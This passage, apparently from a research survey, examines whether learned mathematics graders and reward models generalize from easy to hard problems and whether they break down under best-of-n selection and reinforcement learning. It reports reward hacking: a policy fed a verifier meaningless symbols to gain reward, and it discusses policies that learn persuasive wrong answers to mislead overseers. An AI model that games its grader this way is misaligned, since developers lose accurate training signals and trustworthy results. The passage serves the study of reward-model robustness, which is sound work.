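| MetaMath | DPO | All | Yes | 118 | 28 | 29.2% |
| MetaMath | PPO | Easy | No | 121 | 40 | 32.2% |
| MetaMath | PPO | All | Yes | 128 | 42 | 34.0% |

The best result was 34.0%, compared with 33.0% for the previous best model of its kind, which had trained with answers at every difficulty level. Sun and colleagues presented this as a success for easy-to-hard transfer. But the policy had already solved 144 of the 500 problems before reinforcement learning, which added 23 easy problems and 3 hard ones. The DPO run that never saw a hard question reached the same totals.

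With PPO, the models trained on all questions solved two more hard problems in each collection than the models trained only on easy questions. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size on 262 problems. The comparison also changes two things at once, because the runs on all questions used the grader and the runs on easy questions used only the answer key.

The two DPO runs on MetaMath are closer to a fair comparison, and there adding hard questions made the policy worse. It solved 28 hard problems, compared with 42 without the added questions and 39 before reinforcement learning. A grader that had started to reward convincing mistakes on hard questions could produce this result. But the drop may have some other cause, because the team described a rule that formed a pair only when two solutions' total rewards differed by more than 1.0. The grader's score lies between 0 and 1, and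 hard questions had no answer-key reward to add to it, so under that rule they would produce no pairs.

Training on hard questions alone would be a more direct test, because all of the reward would come from the grader. Sun and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on only hard problems did significantly worse than on easy problems or on all problems, especially for PPO with PRM800K. They took this as a sign that models have trouble generalizing in either direction. The cause could also be a grader that accepts wrong answers, or a policy that finds too few correct solutions to learn from. Even when they sampled up to 1,024 solutions per problem, they found no correct one for many level 5 problems.

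### Labels on hard problems decided when to stop

The team kept the version of each policy that was most accurate on the 500 validation problems, which came from all five levels. Correct answers to hard problems therefore affected the result, even though they were not used in the reward. Suppose a policy's accuracy on hard problems rises from 15% to 16% and then falls to 10% as training continues, while the grader's score rises throughout. Someone who sees only the grader's score would keep the 10% version, while someone with labels for the hard problems could keep the 16% version.

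This is a small amount of supervision, since it is only used to pick one version from each run. But it can hide over-optimization, which is the failure the argument predicts. A developer with no way to check answers to hard problems couldn't use this method. Accuracy on easy problems isn't a good replacement, because in the DPO run on PRM800K it rose from 28.2% to 42.0% while the number of hard problems solved stayed at 32.

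The training setup also limited how far a policy could exploit the grader. PPO penalized moving too far from the starting policy and ran for at most 500 steps. The answer key covered the easy questions, about 45% of the dataset, so a policy that habitually wrote convincing wrong answers would have lost reward on them. That may have discouraged this habit on hard questions too.

Later work supports this kind of mixture. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) examined a mathematics reward model on answers that rule-based checkers have trouble verifying. It found that reward models could generalize to these answers, but that neither they nor the rules were sufficient alone. It therefore anchors the reward to the rule-based check and uses the reward model to add detail. This helps when every problem has a check, even an overly strict one, but Sun's hard questions had none.

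### Models that answer questions

Hase and colleagues found strong transfer in the same year, but in models that answer questions rather than grade answers. In some of their experiments, the "training" was only about ten solved examples in the prompt. They suggest that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, regardless of the difficulty of the question, which would explain why so few are enough. This doesn't settle whether the examples would draw out a grader's knowledge of what is correct or of what correct solutions usually look like.

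A test question also stays the same no matter how a model answers it, so even perfect transfer in Hase's experiments would leave the last two steps of the argument untested.

Kordi and colleagues, who found much weaker transfer, ranked their questions with a formula from educational testing. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

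A model whose ability equals a problem's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and one whose ability is a unit higher has about a 73% chance. Kordi's team sorted each dataset into ten bands of difficulty, trained models on one band at a time and tested them on the others. Transfer was best between neighboring bands. Levels 3 and 4 of MATH are also neighbors, so Sun's easy and hard problems may be close enough for transfer that wouldn't extend to much harder problems. Kordi's team used supervised training on answers, so applying their result to graders is an extrapolation.

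Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the same question with reinforcement learning in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*. They trained a separate model on each of the five levels of MATH and tested every model on all five. Models trained on harder levels did well on easier ones, but models trained on easier levels did poorly on harder ones, and the gap widened with difficulty. The five models had nearly identical average scores, so the averages alone would not have shown this.

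The result from Chen's team suggests that practice on easy problems can't fully replace practice on hard ones, which makes good graders for hard problems more valuable. It also contrasts with Sun's finding that hard questions alone made poor training material. Part of the difference may be that Chen's team had correct answers at every level, while Sun's had them only at the easy levels. Chen's team also used much stronger models, which would have found more correct solutions to learn from.

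### Levels 4 and 5 are no longer hard

Sun's best 7B policy solved 34.0% of MATH500. Chen and colleagues used a model of the same size, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 68.8% on MATH before they trained it. Training on a tenth of the training problems raised its score to 73.6%, and training on all of them raised it to 74.0%. Training directly on the test problems also gave 74.0%. Since seeing the test in advance gave no advantage, the benchmark can no longer distinguish a method that generalizes well from one that doesn't.

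Current models are far beyond this, as GPT-6 Astra's results on research calculations in physics show. A test of graders on MATH would therefore measure something different now, because a grader that can solve a problem can compare its own answer with the policy's, and persuasive working would then matter much less. Sun's graders came from the same family of weak models as the policies and usually couldn't check answers this way. To repeat the experiment, researchers would need problems that the new grader can't solve but whose answers are known, and those are now much more expensive to collect.

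### When something stands out more than truth

More recent evidence about judging answers, rather than writing them, is less encouraging. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect. One method they used to tell the solutions apart was an easy-to-hard probe, a simple classifier that computes a truth score from the model's internal activations. They trained it on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

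The team then gave one solution in each pair, chosen at random, a feature unrelated to correctness. In one version, the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with that solution. In others, the solution had extra punctuation or a different verb tense. None of these features should affect a grader that tracks truth. Performance fell most for the features that stood out most to the model, and no technique the team tried handled the problem reliably. The same problem arose with politicians' statements, where most methods picked up political leaning even when prompted about factual accuracy.

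The team also mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements, which have no correct answer. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics, but the existing methods again did significantly worse than on ordinary data. Combining easy labels with methods that need no labels only partly helped. This is a separate danger for a grader of hard problems, which may give a confident score to a solution it cannot judge.

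These tests are harsher than Sun's in some ways, because comparing two numbers is very different from checking a word problem, and the model had to judge each solution without writing out any reasoning. They are milder in that Canavan and colleagues attached the features at random, so the correct solution had them half the time. But training a policy against such a grader would reward any feature that raised the score, including on wrong answers.

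## What reward models learn when several rules fit the same labels

Sun's reward models may have learned to check solutions or only to recognize what correct solutions usually look like, and their results fit both possibilities. Finding out which rule a grader has learned requires testing it on answers to which the two rules give different scores. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) ran tests of this kind on many types of data in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. They didn't train a policy on the graders' scores, so the study is evidence about the rules graders learn when answers aren't optimized to fool them.

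### How the tests worked

The main grader was LLaMA-30B, a language model whose last layer the team replaced with one that outputs a single score. It compares two responses to the same instruction:

chance that A is better = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The team fine-tuned the grader on one set of response pairs and tested it on a different set. They called each combination of training and test sets a distribution shift, and built 69 of them in eight categories. Six categories make the test data very different from the training data, for example by changing the skill, the difficulty or the language. Of the other two, one tests whether the grader prefers responses that imitate human weaknesses, and the other tests whether it relies on a feature that happened to go with good responses in training. The team then selected 15 varied shifts that ordinary fine-tuning handled badly, and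 released them as the GENIES benchmark.

Random guessing scores 50% on each of these tests. To estimate the highest score the model could reach, the team also fine-tuned it on the test task itself. It then scored close to 100% on most tasks, so a low score after training on other data usually means the grader applied the wrong rule to something it was able to judge.

### Good results from easy to hard

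Six of the shifts go from easy problems to hard ones. One uses Raven matrices, puzzles in which the task is to find the missing shape that completes the pattern in a grid. After training on easy puzzles, LLaMA-30B reached 75% on much harder ones, though the paper describes this figure as accuracy in one place and as a share of the model's ceiling in another. In programming, a grader trained on easy problems did slightly worse on hard ones than the original model did by picking the response to which it assigned a higher probability.

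Transfer between some unrelated subjects was even better. For example, training on Python problems gave 84% accuracy on questions about US history. For these categories, the team had asked ChatGPT for responses that failed the instruction but were hard to recognize as bad, so the wrong responses weren't all careless.

The shifts with traps show that the graders often hadn't learned a general rule such as "prefer the response that follows the instruction", although the preceding results alone might suggest that they had.

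### A shift that separates two rules

In one shift, the better response is the shorter one in every training pair and the longer one in every test pair. The pairs below are made-up examples.

| | Training pair | Test pair |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Name a primary color. | Explain how to boil an egg. |
| Better response | Red. | Lower it into boiling water, wait eight minutes, then cool it under the tap. |
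| Worse response | Purple, which painters often use to suggest royalty. | Warm it up. |
| Choice of a grader that prefers whatever follows the instruction | Better response | Better response |
| Choice of a grader that prefers whatever is shorter | Better response | Worse response |

Judging by quality and judging by length both fit every training label. The published scores imply that the fine-tuned grader chose the better response in almost none of the test pairs, so it had learned to judge by length.

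The team then added some test-style pairs to the training data. In some shifts other than length, replacing 6 of the 650 training examples was enough to change the grader's behavior completely. With length, the grader still followed the rule of preferring shorter responses when 10% of its training examples contradicted it. In a run with 5% exceptions, training loss fell to almost zero, so the grader had fitted the exceptions too. Clymer and colleagues suggest that it may have memorized them before unlearning the rule.

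Adding plausible errors to easy training data may not stop a grader from judging by plausibility. The grader can fit all the new labels by memorizing those errors as exceptions, and it will still accept new errors that look right. Adding many varied errors should make memorizing harder.

### Bribes, misconceptions and trick questions

Other shifts test rules that are harder to see in the data. One set of instructions offers the responder a reward for disobeying. In a simplified example, the responder is told to name an animal that barks and to use no capital letters, but would earn $100 for answering in capitals. A grader that judges whether the response follows the instruction should prefer "dog", while one that has learned to prefer what a person would plausibly write might choose "DOG".

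The table gives LLaMA-30B's accuracy on several of these tests. The "likelier text" column gives its accuracy before fine-tuning, when it chose the response to which it assigned a higher probability.

| Training data | Test | Likelier text | After training | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Rewards for disobeying | 48.3% | 45.6% | 91.9% |
| Programming | Common misconceptions | 40.7% | 58.8% | 93.9% |
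| Programming | Requests for a wrong answer | 18.4% | 42.4% | 95.2% |
| Raven matrices | Trick questions that people often get wrong | 36.8% | 13.2% | 100% |
| Raven matrices | Sycophancy, or pandering to the user | 51.6% | 94.4% | 96.8% |

The result for trick questions is especially bad, because the grader preferred the typical human mistake in most pairs even though it could learn to avoid that mistake every time. On the bribes, accuracy was close to chance, which is much too low for a grader that judges obedience but well above the near-zero score of one that always favored taking the money. The graders may have been using some mixture of rules, or features that have little to do with either rule.

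The last row shows a puzzling success. According to the published scores, the grader rejected sycophantic responses almost every time after training on shape puzzles, but was only about 42% accurate after training on a mixture of everyday instructions and exam questions. A developer would probably have expected the mixture to work better.

### Why the graders favored internet-like text

Many of the responses the graders preferred resembled what an agreeable, fallible or self-interested person might write online, and the team concluded that the graders favored "personas that resemble internet text". The team measured this resemblance using perplexity, which is low when the original language model assigns a high probability to a text. The fine-tuned grader chose the correct response in 66% of test pairs on average, but it chose the lower-perplexity response in 70%. It also tended to fail on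 examples where the lower-perplexity response was wrong.

One of the three explanations the team considered was that both made mistakes on examples the model couldn't judge. But the model's ceiling was close to 100% almost everywhere and barely correlated with its accuracy after training on other data.

Another possible explanation was that the grader had learned the perplexity rule from the training labels. Good responses usually had lower perplexity there, since there are many ways to get an answer wrong and few ways to get it right. In that case, graders should have relied on perplexity most when it fit their training labels best, but the correlation between reliance and fit was weak, at about 0.2. When the team trained graders on data where the likelier response was usually worse, the overlap with the perplexity rule disappeared but didn't reverse.

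The remaining explanation is that pretraining makes some features more salient to the model, so fine-tuning picks them up first. Helpfulness and agreeableness are common in internet text, and a grader might learn them without using perplexity itself. The team found only weak evidence for this explanation. If it is right, whether a grader learns truth or plausibility depends on which features pretraining made salient, as well as on which rule is simpler to state.

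As the graders grew from 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, their accuracy improved on the shifts without traps but not, on average, on the shifts with traps. The larger graders' mistakes also overlapped more with the perplexity rule's mistakes than the smaller graders' did.

### Reading the model's internal representations

If a model already represents whether a response follows an instruction, developers might read that representation directly instead of hoping that fine-tuning teaches the model to use it. The team tried several ways of doing this. The most successful, mass mean shift, records the model's activations on good and bad training responses, averages each group, and subtracts the bad average from the good one to get a direction. Given two new responses, it chooses the one whose activations lie further in that direction.

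To compare methods, the team measured how much each improved on the perplexity rule, relative to the ceiling:

improvement = (accuracy after training − accuracy of the perplexity rule) / ceiling

For the grader trained on programming and tested on misconceptions, this is (58.8 − 40.7) / 93.9, or about 19%. Mass mean shift averaged 12% over the 15 benchmark shifts, and ordinary fine-tuning averaged 4%. A method that reached the ceiling on every shift would have averaged 48%.

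Ordinary fine-tuning reached 94% accuracy, against 86% for the other method, when training and test data came from the same source. A developer who tested only on data from that source would therefore have picked the method that transferred less well.

But the averages overstate the advantage of mass mean shift, because nearly two thirds of it comes from the length shift. On that shift, ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.00 and mass mean shift scored 0.63, but random guessing scored 0.52. Mass mean shift had mostly avoided learning the wrong rule, but its accuracy was only around 60%. On 6 of the 15 shifts, it was close to chance or worse.

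The team also tried to isolate truthfulness by asking whether a response followed the instruction and comparing the model's activations for the answers "Yes" and "No". Length and style are the same in both versions, so they should cancel out. These methods were competitive but did no better than mass mean shift.

### Newer tests

More recent work supports parts of this account. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same small Llama 3.2 reward model on 25 different subsets of the data, so that each pair of responses was in the training data for 20 runs and absent for 5. They then calculated:

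memorization = average probability given to the preferred response when the pair was in training − the same average when it was not

If the figures are 0.9 and 0.4, memorization is 0.5. The reward models favored longer, more complex and more compliant responses on unseen pairs, and memorized many of the cases where people had preferred something else. Clymer's team suspected the same pattern in the length shift, but here it appeared in ordinary preference data that wasn't designed to mislead the models. A repeat with a larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions. The labels recorded what people preferred, though, and people may sometimes have preferred a longer answer because it was better.

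There is also better evidence for the influence of pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what is the greatest thing ever. One developer had built two of the reward models with the same preference data, one from Google's Gemma and one from Meta's Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom". The researchers traced such differences to the probabilities in the original pretrained models, and found that they were surprisingly durable as the amount of preference data changed. The study shows that two graders trained on identical labels can end up with different preferences, but it doesn't show that pretraining makes graders prefer plausibility to truth, because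 these questions have no correct answer.

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues found that models repeatedly switch between ways of solving a task during pretraining, sometimes favoring what sounds true over what is true. Whether a model ends up with this preference may therefore depend on when pretraining stops.

The 2026 tests by Canavan and colleagues come closest to GENIES, although they used prompts and simple probes instead of fine-tuning. They attached various features to mathematics solutions. A character's agreement lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points, while extra punctuation usually changed it by less than 5 points and a different verb tense by less than 2. This fits the idea that graders follow the most salient feature.

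The team got a more encouraging result when they tested the probe they had trained on comparing numbers on a different task, separating safe computer commands from malicious ones. With the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the probe ranked a safe example above a malicious one 87% of the time, compared with 67% for the 8-billion version. Scale clearly helped here, but the team hadn't added a misleading feature to this task.

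Standard benchmarks can miss these problems because their own labels contain shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a search for surface features that predict the preferred response in RewardBench 2, a widely used test of reward models. These features included a teacherly opening in responses to mathematics questions and headers in responses to factual questions. A grader could gain points by relying on either feature without checking the mathematics or the facts.

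The exact failures in GENIES probably don't carry over to the strongest graders of 2026. LLaMA-30B had to score a response at once, while many current graders reason in text first and could detect that an instruction forbids capital letters. The newer studies also used fairly small or older open models. The cause seems more likely to carry over, since developers still build graders from pretrained models and train them on labels that fit more than one rule. With a stronger grader, the rules may give different scores only on harder problems.

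### The test answers were fixed

GENIES supports the first two steps of the argument about persuasive answers. Graders can fit their training labels with the wrong rule, and good results on harder or unfamiliar problems don't rule this out. GENIES does not test the last two steps, because the responses stayed the same whatever the grader preferred. Clymer and colleagues point out that a reward model used to train a policy has to generalize well in the worst case, since the policy may learn to exploit its weaknesses.

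A grader that prefers shorter answers could score 90% on a test where the shorter answer is usually better, but a policy trained against that grader could still learn to write short, useless answers.

Every test pair also contained a better and a worse response, usually one clearly good and one clearly bad. Choosing correctly between them doesn't show how a grader would rank a hundred wrong answers from a policy that can't solve the problem.

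## Choosing the answer a learned mathematics grader likes best

GENIES used a fixed set of test answers. With best-of-n, the system instead returns whichever of a policy's n answers gets the highest score from the grader. This selection is enough to shift the returned answers from honest to persuasive.

Suppose a policy can't solve a certain problem, and the grader wrongly accepts 2% of its wrong answers. A single answer then has a 2% chance of acceptance. If the policy writes 100 independent answers, the grader will probably accept at least one:

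chance of at least one acceptance = 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

Each of the 100 answers is honest, but the one the system returns is persuasive, because the system selected it by the grader's score. The false acceptance rate is 2% for the policy's answers and 87% for the answers that best-of-100 returns.

Developers usually know only the average rate across many problems, and different patterns of error can produce the same average. If a grader accepted every wrong answer to one problem in fifty and no wrong answers to the rest, the average would still be 2%, but extra samples wouldn't raise it. Real graders probably fall in between, since wrong answers to the same problem often share a mistake.

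### When correct answers are rare

If the policy sometimes solves the problem, the grader's mistakes have to compete with correct answers. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, work out the balance for a grader that accepts every correct answer. If α is the policy's chance of being right and ε is the false acceptance rate, then:

share of accepted answers that are wrong = (1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε)

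With ε at 2%, about 2% of accepted answers are wrong on a problem the policy solves half the time, but 66% are wrong on a problem it solves 1% of the time.

This formula doesn't include the number of samples, so taking more samples per problem doesn't change the share for any one problem. But it does produce accepted answers to more of the hardest problems, where the share is highest. This matters to developers who train a policy on the accepted answers.

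To test this, Rao's team had the model Qwen3-8B write up to eight solutions per problem and accepted those whose final answer matched the key. Three mathematics PhDs then rechecked 100 accepted solutions from each of three groups. They rejected 28% on problems where the model first matched the key within two attempts, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. Most of the rejected solutions presumably reached the right answer through bad reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model given the same kind of task, rejected only 7%, 10% and 13%. It either applied a looser standard or missed many of the flaws, and a learned grader might miss them too.

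*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that, on Cobbe's grade-school problems and on MATH, the share of problems with at least one correct sample kept rising as the policy wrote more solutions, but the accuracy of the reward model's choices levelled off at around 100 samples. Beyond that point, more and more problems had a correct solution that the reward model did not choose.

### Correctness that rises and then falls

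Accuracy can also fall as the number of samples grows, as it did for one of Cobbe's verifiers. In a small experiment on MATH, a researcher looked for the same pattern with deliberately weak models. Language models such as Zephyr 1.6B, which is poor at mathematics, wrote many solutions to each problem. The researcher trained classifiers on about 15,000 pairs of solutions, each with one correct and one incorrect, then used the classifiers to pick the best of n solutions to new problems. As n grew, the share of chosen solutions with a correct final answer often rose and then fell.

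These classifiers learned from the same kind of solutions they later judged, unlike the graders that Sun's team trained on easy problems. A jump in difficulty therefore can't explain the fall. Both that jump and selection would affect a grader trained only on easy problems.

In a second experiment, the researcher gave the selection a slight preference for wrong reasoning. A stronger judge, built from DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, also scored the solutions, and the system chose the one with the highest value of:

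(1 − ε) × weak score − ε × strong score

ε sets the strength of the preference for wrong reasoning. When ε is zero, this is ordinary best-of-n. When it is small, the weak score still decides most choices, but near-ties go to the solution that the strong judge rates lower. Suppose a correct solution has a weak score of 0.90 and a strong score of 0.95, while a wrong one has 0.89 and 0.05. With ε at 0.05, the correct solution gets a combined score of about 0.81 and the wrong one about 0.84. The system returns the wrong one, even though its weak score is 0.01 lower.

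Correctness fell a lot before the weak score dropped, so a developer who watched only the weak score would have noticed almost nothing. Choosing from fewer answers would have been safer here, probably because a larger pool contains more near-ties at the top.

The researcher presented these as quick results and cautioned against reading too much into them. Best-of-n doesn't capture the dynamics of real training. Developers rarely face a grader that imitates a weaker one while working against them, and if they already have the weaker grader's score, they may not need an untrusted grader at all. The untrusted model is more likely to be the policy, which would have to write subtly bad reasoning itself, and that is probably harder than recognizing it. A policy can learn to do this if training rewards it for misleading its overseer, but these experiments didn't train the policy that way.

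### Measuring the rise and fall

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) fitted curves to this pattern for responses to everyday instructions. Human labels were too expensive, so the labels came from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The team used these labels to train smaller graders, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized responses for a small grader's score and recorded the gold model's score.

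They measured how far optimization had moved the responses with the KL divergence. This is the average, over responses from the new policy, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each has become. The distance d in their curves is its square root:

d = √KL

For best-of-n, the divergence follows from the number of samples, using natural logarithms:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With one sample it is zero. With 100 samples it is about 3.6, so d is 1.9. With 60,000 samples it is about 10, so d is 3.2, which is less than double the distance for 600 times as many samples.

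The table shows the two curves and their consequences. The gain is the rise in the gold score over the starting policy. The constants α and β describe the early rise and the later loss, and the team fitted them separately for each method.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain at distance d | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | βe^(α/β − 1) |
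| Distance at which the gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |

The curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1.

If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, or about 148 samples. The gain disappears at d = 4, which would take about 24 million samples. Best-of-n therefore rarely gets far past its peak when the grader is reasonably good. It also can't make any particular answer more than n times as likely. If the policy writes a certain convincing mistake once in a million answers, best-of-100 returns it at most once in 10,000. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each step starts from the policy the previous step produced.

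Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to 1,000 samples, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000. Graders withstood optimization better when they were larger or trained on more data. A larger policy gained less from optimization but didn't over-optimize more. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n for both the rise and the fall in true score, so equal KL divergence doesn't mean equal optimization pressure in the two methods.

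The gold model was the truth by definition in these experiments, so the results don't cover cases in which people make mistakes. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

### What later work changed

The fits come from GPT-3 models, and later studies have changed how much developers can learn from them about current graders. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), for example, found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

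Gao's team found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* and tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The best achievable gain grows roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the grader. Going from 600 comparisons to 360,000 doubles log M, so the gain grows by only about 41%. Their theory also implies that the KL budget should grow roughly in line with log M. A policy that exceeds this budget risks over-optimizing the grader.

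Other work showed that the curve needn't fall at all. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a grader that adds the same amount to every answer's true score. This doesn't change the ranking, so best-of-n still picks the same answers.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, explain more generally when a fall occurs. Rank a policy's answers to a problem by score, from u = 0 at the bottom to u = 1 at the top, and let Q(u) be the share of correct answers at rank u. Then:

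accuracy of best-of-n = ∫ Q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du, taken from 0 to 1

As n grows, almost all the weight moves to the top ranks. With 64 samples, about half of the chosen answers come from the top 1% of ranks. Accuracy can therefore fall as n grows only if Q decreases somewhere, and a fall at large n comes from the very top of the range.

Whether accuracy eventually falls as the grader chooses among more answers depends on the grader's errors. If each score is the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, accuracy keeps rising. With Laplace noise, which produces huge errors more often than normal noise does, accuracy levels off but stays above that of a random choice. If huge errors are much more common still, as with noise from a Student-t distribution, an extreme score eventually carries almost no information about the answer, and accuracy drifts back toward that of a random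 choice. It can fall below that level if the grader's errors vary most on bad answers, because those answers then get the most extreme scores.

Gui's team tested four reward models on MATH500 and the grade-school problems, with 256 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the reward models saw both question and answer, none showed a statistically supported fall in accuracy as the number of samples grew. In a wider test of 13 reward models on five tasks, answers with scores in the top eighth were correct less often than average in 6 of the 65 combinations, all of them in programming. In one of these combinations, choosing the program that Nemotron-340B scored highest out of 32 was 7.6 percentage points worse than choosing at random. Accuracy could still fall with more samples than the team tested.

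Weaker graders still fail on easy mathematics. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) used the general-purpose reward model OASST to choose among answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Accuracy on the grade-school problems peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 samples. A stronger grader doesn't always prevent such a drop. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) used a recent Skywork reward model to choose among at most 48 answers to each question from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Accuracy fell after an early peak while the reward model's score kept rising.

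Yu and colleagues reduced the problem by penalizing unusual answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on the policy's ordinary answers, then subtracted a multiple of its prediction error from each score. Accuracy with 512 samples rose to 81.1%. Choosing by the penalty alone gave 80.3%, so the reward model's score added little. The method relies on convincing mistakes being unusual, so a mistake the policy makes routinely would receive little penalty.

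### One verifier before and after training

None of these best-of-n tests changes the policy. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison needed to test the argument by measuring a trained verifier's accuracy on the original policy's answers and on answers from a policy trained against that verifier.

They used an artificial task instead of real mathematics. The input is five numbers, and a hidden rule doubles each one and adds 5. An answer is correct if it contains the five results in a row. For the input 1, 2, 5, 3, 8, it must contain 7, 9, 15, 11, 21, with or without other numbers before or after. Both the policy and the verifier were versions of GPT2-xl, a small older language model. They trained the verifier on correctly labeled answers from the original policy to predict where the right sequence first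 appears, if at all. They then trained the policy on the verifier's scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original policy.

The verifier had poor accuracy on the trained policy's answers. The team also varied how diverse the original policy's answers were. When they were less diverse, the verifier generalized more easily to new answers from the original policy but was inaccurate outside that narrow range. A developer who tested it only on the original policy's answers would have seen the most reassuring results when those answers were least diverse, which is also when the verifier was most vulnerable.

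A policy trained on the true rewards did better than one trained on the verifier's scores, and Setlur and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the verifier's errors. Even so, training on the verifier's scores usually beat training the policy to imitate correct answers, except when the original answers had little diversity.

This supports the claim that a grader can do well on honest answers but badly once a policy has trained on its scores. But overall accuracy reflects both rejected correct answers and accepted wrong ones, so it doesn't show how much the false acceptance rate rose. The drop may also come partly from answers that were merely unfamiliar to the verifier. Setlur's team didn't make the same comparison on MATH, where they used only best-of-n.

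## Whether accuracy on fixed answers predicts how a grader holds up in training

Setlur's verifier did well on the original policy's answers and badly on those of a policy trained against it. Developers choosing a grader usually see only its accuracy on a fixed set of answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used real mathematics problems instead of an artificial task to test whether this accuracy predicts how well a verifier works as a training reward.

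The verifiers in the study by Huang's team had an easier task than most graders of hard problems. They received the correct final answer and only had to decide whether the policy's answer was equivalent, for example whether 45° equals π/4. The hand-written rules were strict. Nearly every answer they accepted was correct, but they rejected about 14% of the correct ones. The team therefore passed the rejected answers to a language model for a second check, and the policy earned a reward if either check accepted its answer.

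### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

The fixed set had 8,000 answers to problems from four collections. GPT-4o labelled them, and its labels closely matched those of two people on a sample of 1,000. For the second check, the team measured precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) and recall (the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts).

The team then fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on about 20,000 judgements that matched GPT-4o's. Average precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and recall from 0.49 to 0.62. Some of this gain may come from a better prompt, because only the fine-tuned version saw the original question.

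The fine-tuned verifier was more accurate than the original but did worse as a reward. The team used it to train Qwen2.5-7B, and regularly had GPT-4o, as an oracle, mark 1,000 of the policy's answers against the answer key. After about 450 iterations, the training reward rose sharply above the oracle's marks, which later fell steeply. Even the policy's best version averaged only 55.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% from training with the rules alone and 57.3% with the original verifier. The same split appeared with another mathematics collection and with general science questions.

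The policy had learned to exploit the verifier by submitting meaningless symbols or text instead of an answer. No person would find such an answer persuasive, and a grader that tracked plausibility should reject it. The experiment therefore shows that training can expose errors that a fixed test misses, but not that it makes wrong answers more convincing.

The false acceptance rate on fixed answers did not predict problems in training either. On DeepScaleR, the dataset used for training, random guessing had a precision of 0.07, so about 7% of the answers in this test were correct. Given that share, the published precision and recall imply that the original and fine-tuned verifiers both accepted roughly 2% of wrong answers.

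Huang's team next attacked the verifiers with 13 kinds of worthless or manipulative answer to 471 problems. The table compares the results with the fixed-set averages. The attack column gives the highest success rate among six representative kinds of answer.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Most successful attack | Exploited in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DeepSeek model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 25.5% | No |
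| Fine-tuned DeepSeek model | 0.73 | 0.62 | 35.0% | Yes |
| general-verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 28.5% | No |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.1% | No |

The two verifiers with a precision of 0.90 look similar on the fixed set but very different under attack. The attacks didn't fully predict what happened in training either, since they often fooled two verifiers that the policy never exploited. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies weren't strong enough to find those weaknesses.

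xVerify gives its verdict immediately, while the other three reason in text first. Reasoning should help a grader check a hard solution, but Huang and colleagues suggest that it also gives a misleading answer more opportunity to steer the verdict. The verifiers also differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

### When accuracy does help

Accuracy on fixed answers has some predictive value. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training on medical and science questions with two graders. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of stronger models on 76–82% of fixed verdicts, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%. The policy trained with the weaker grader peaked at step 200, while the one trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the end. Gupta and Joshi cite another study with a similar pattern, in which judges with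 at most 81% accuracy made a policy worse and judges with at least 92% made it better.

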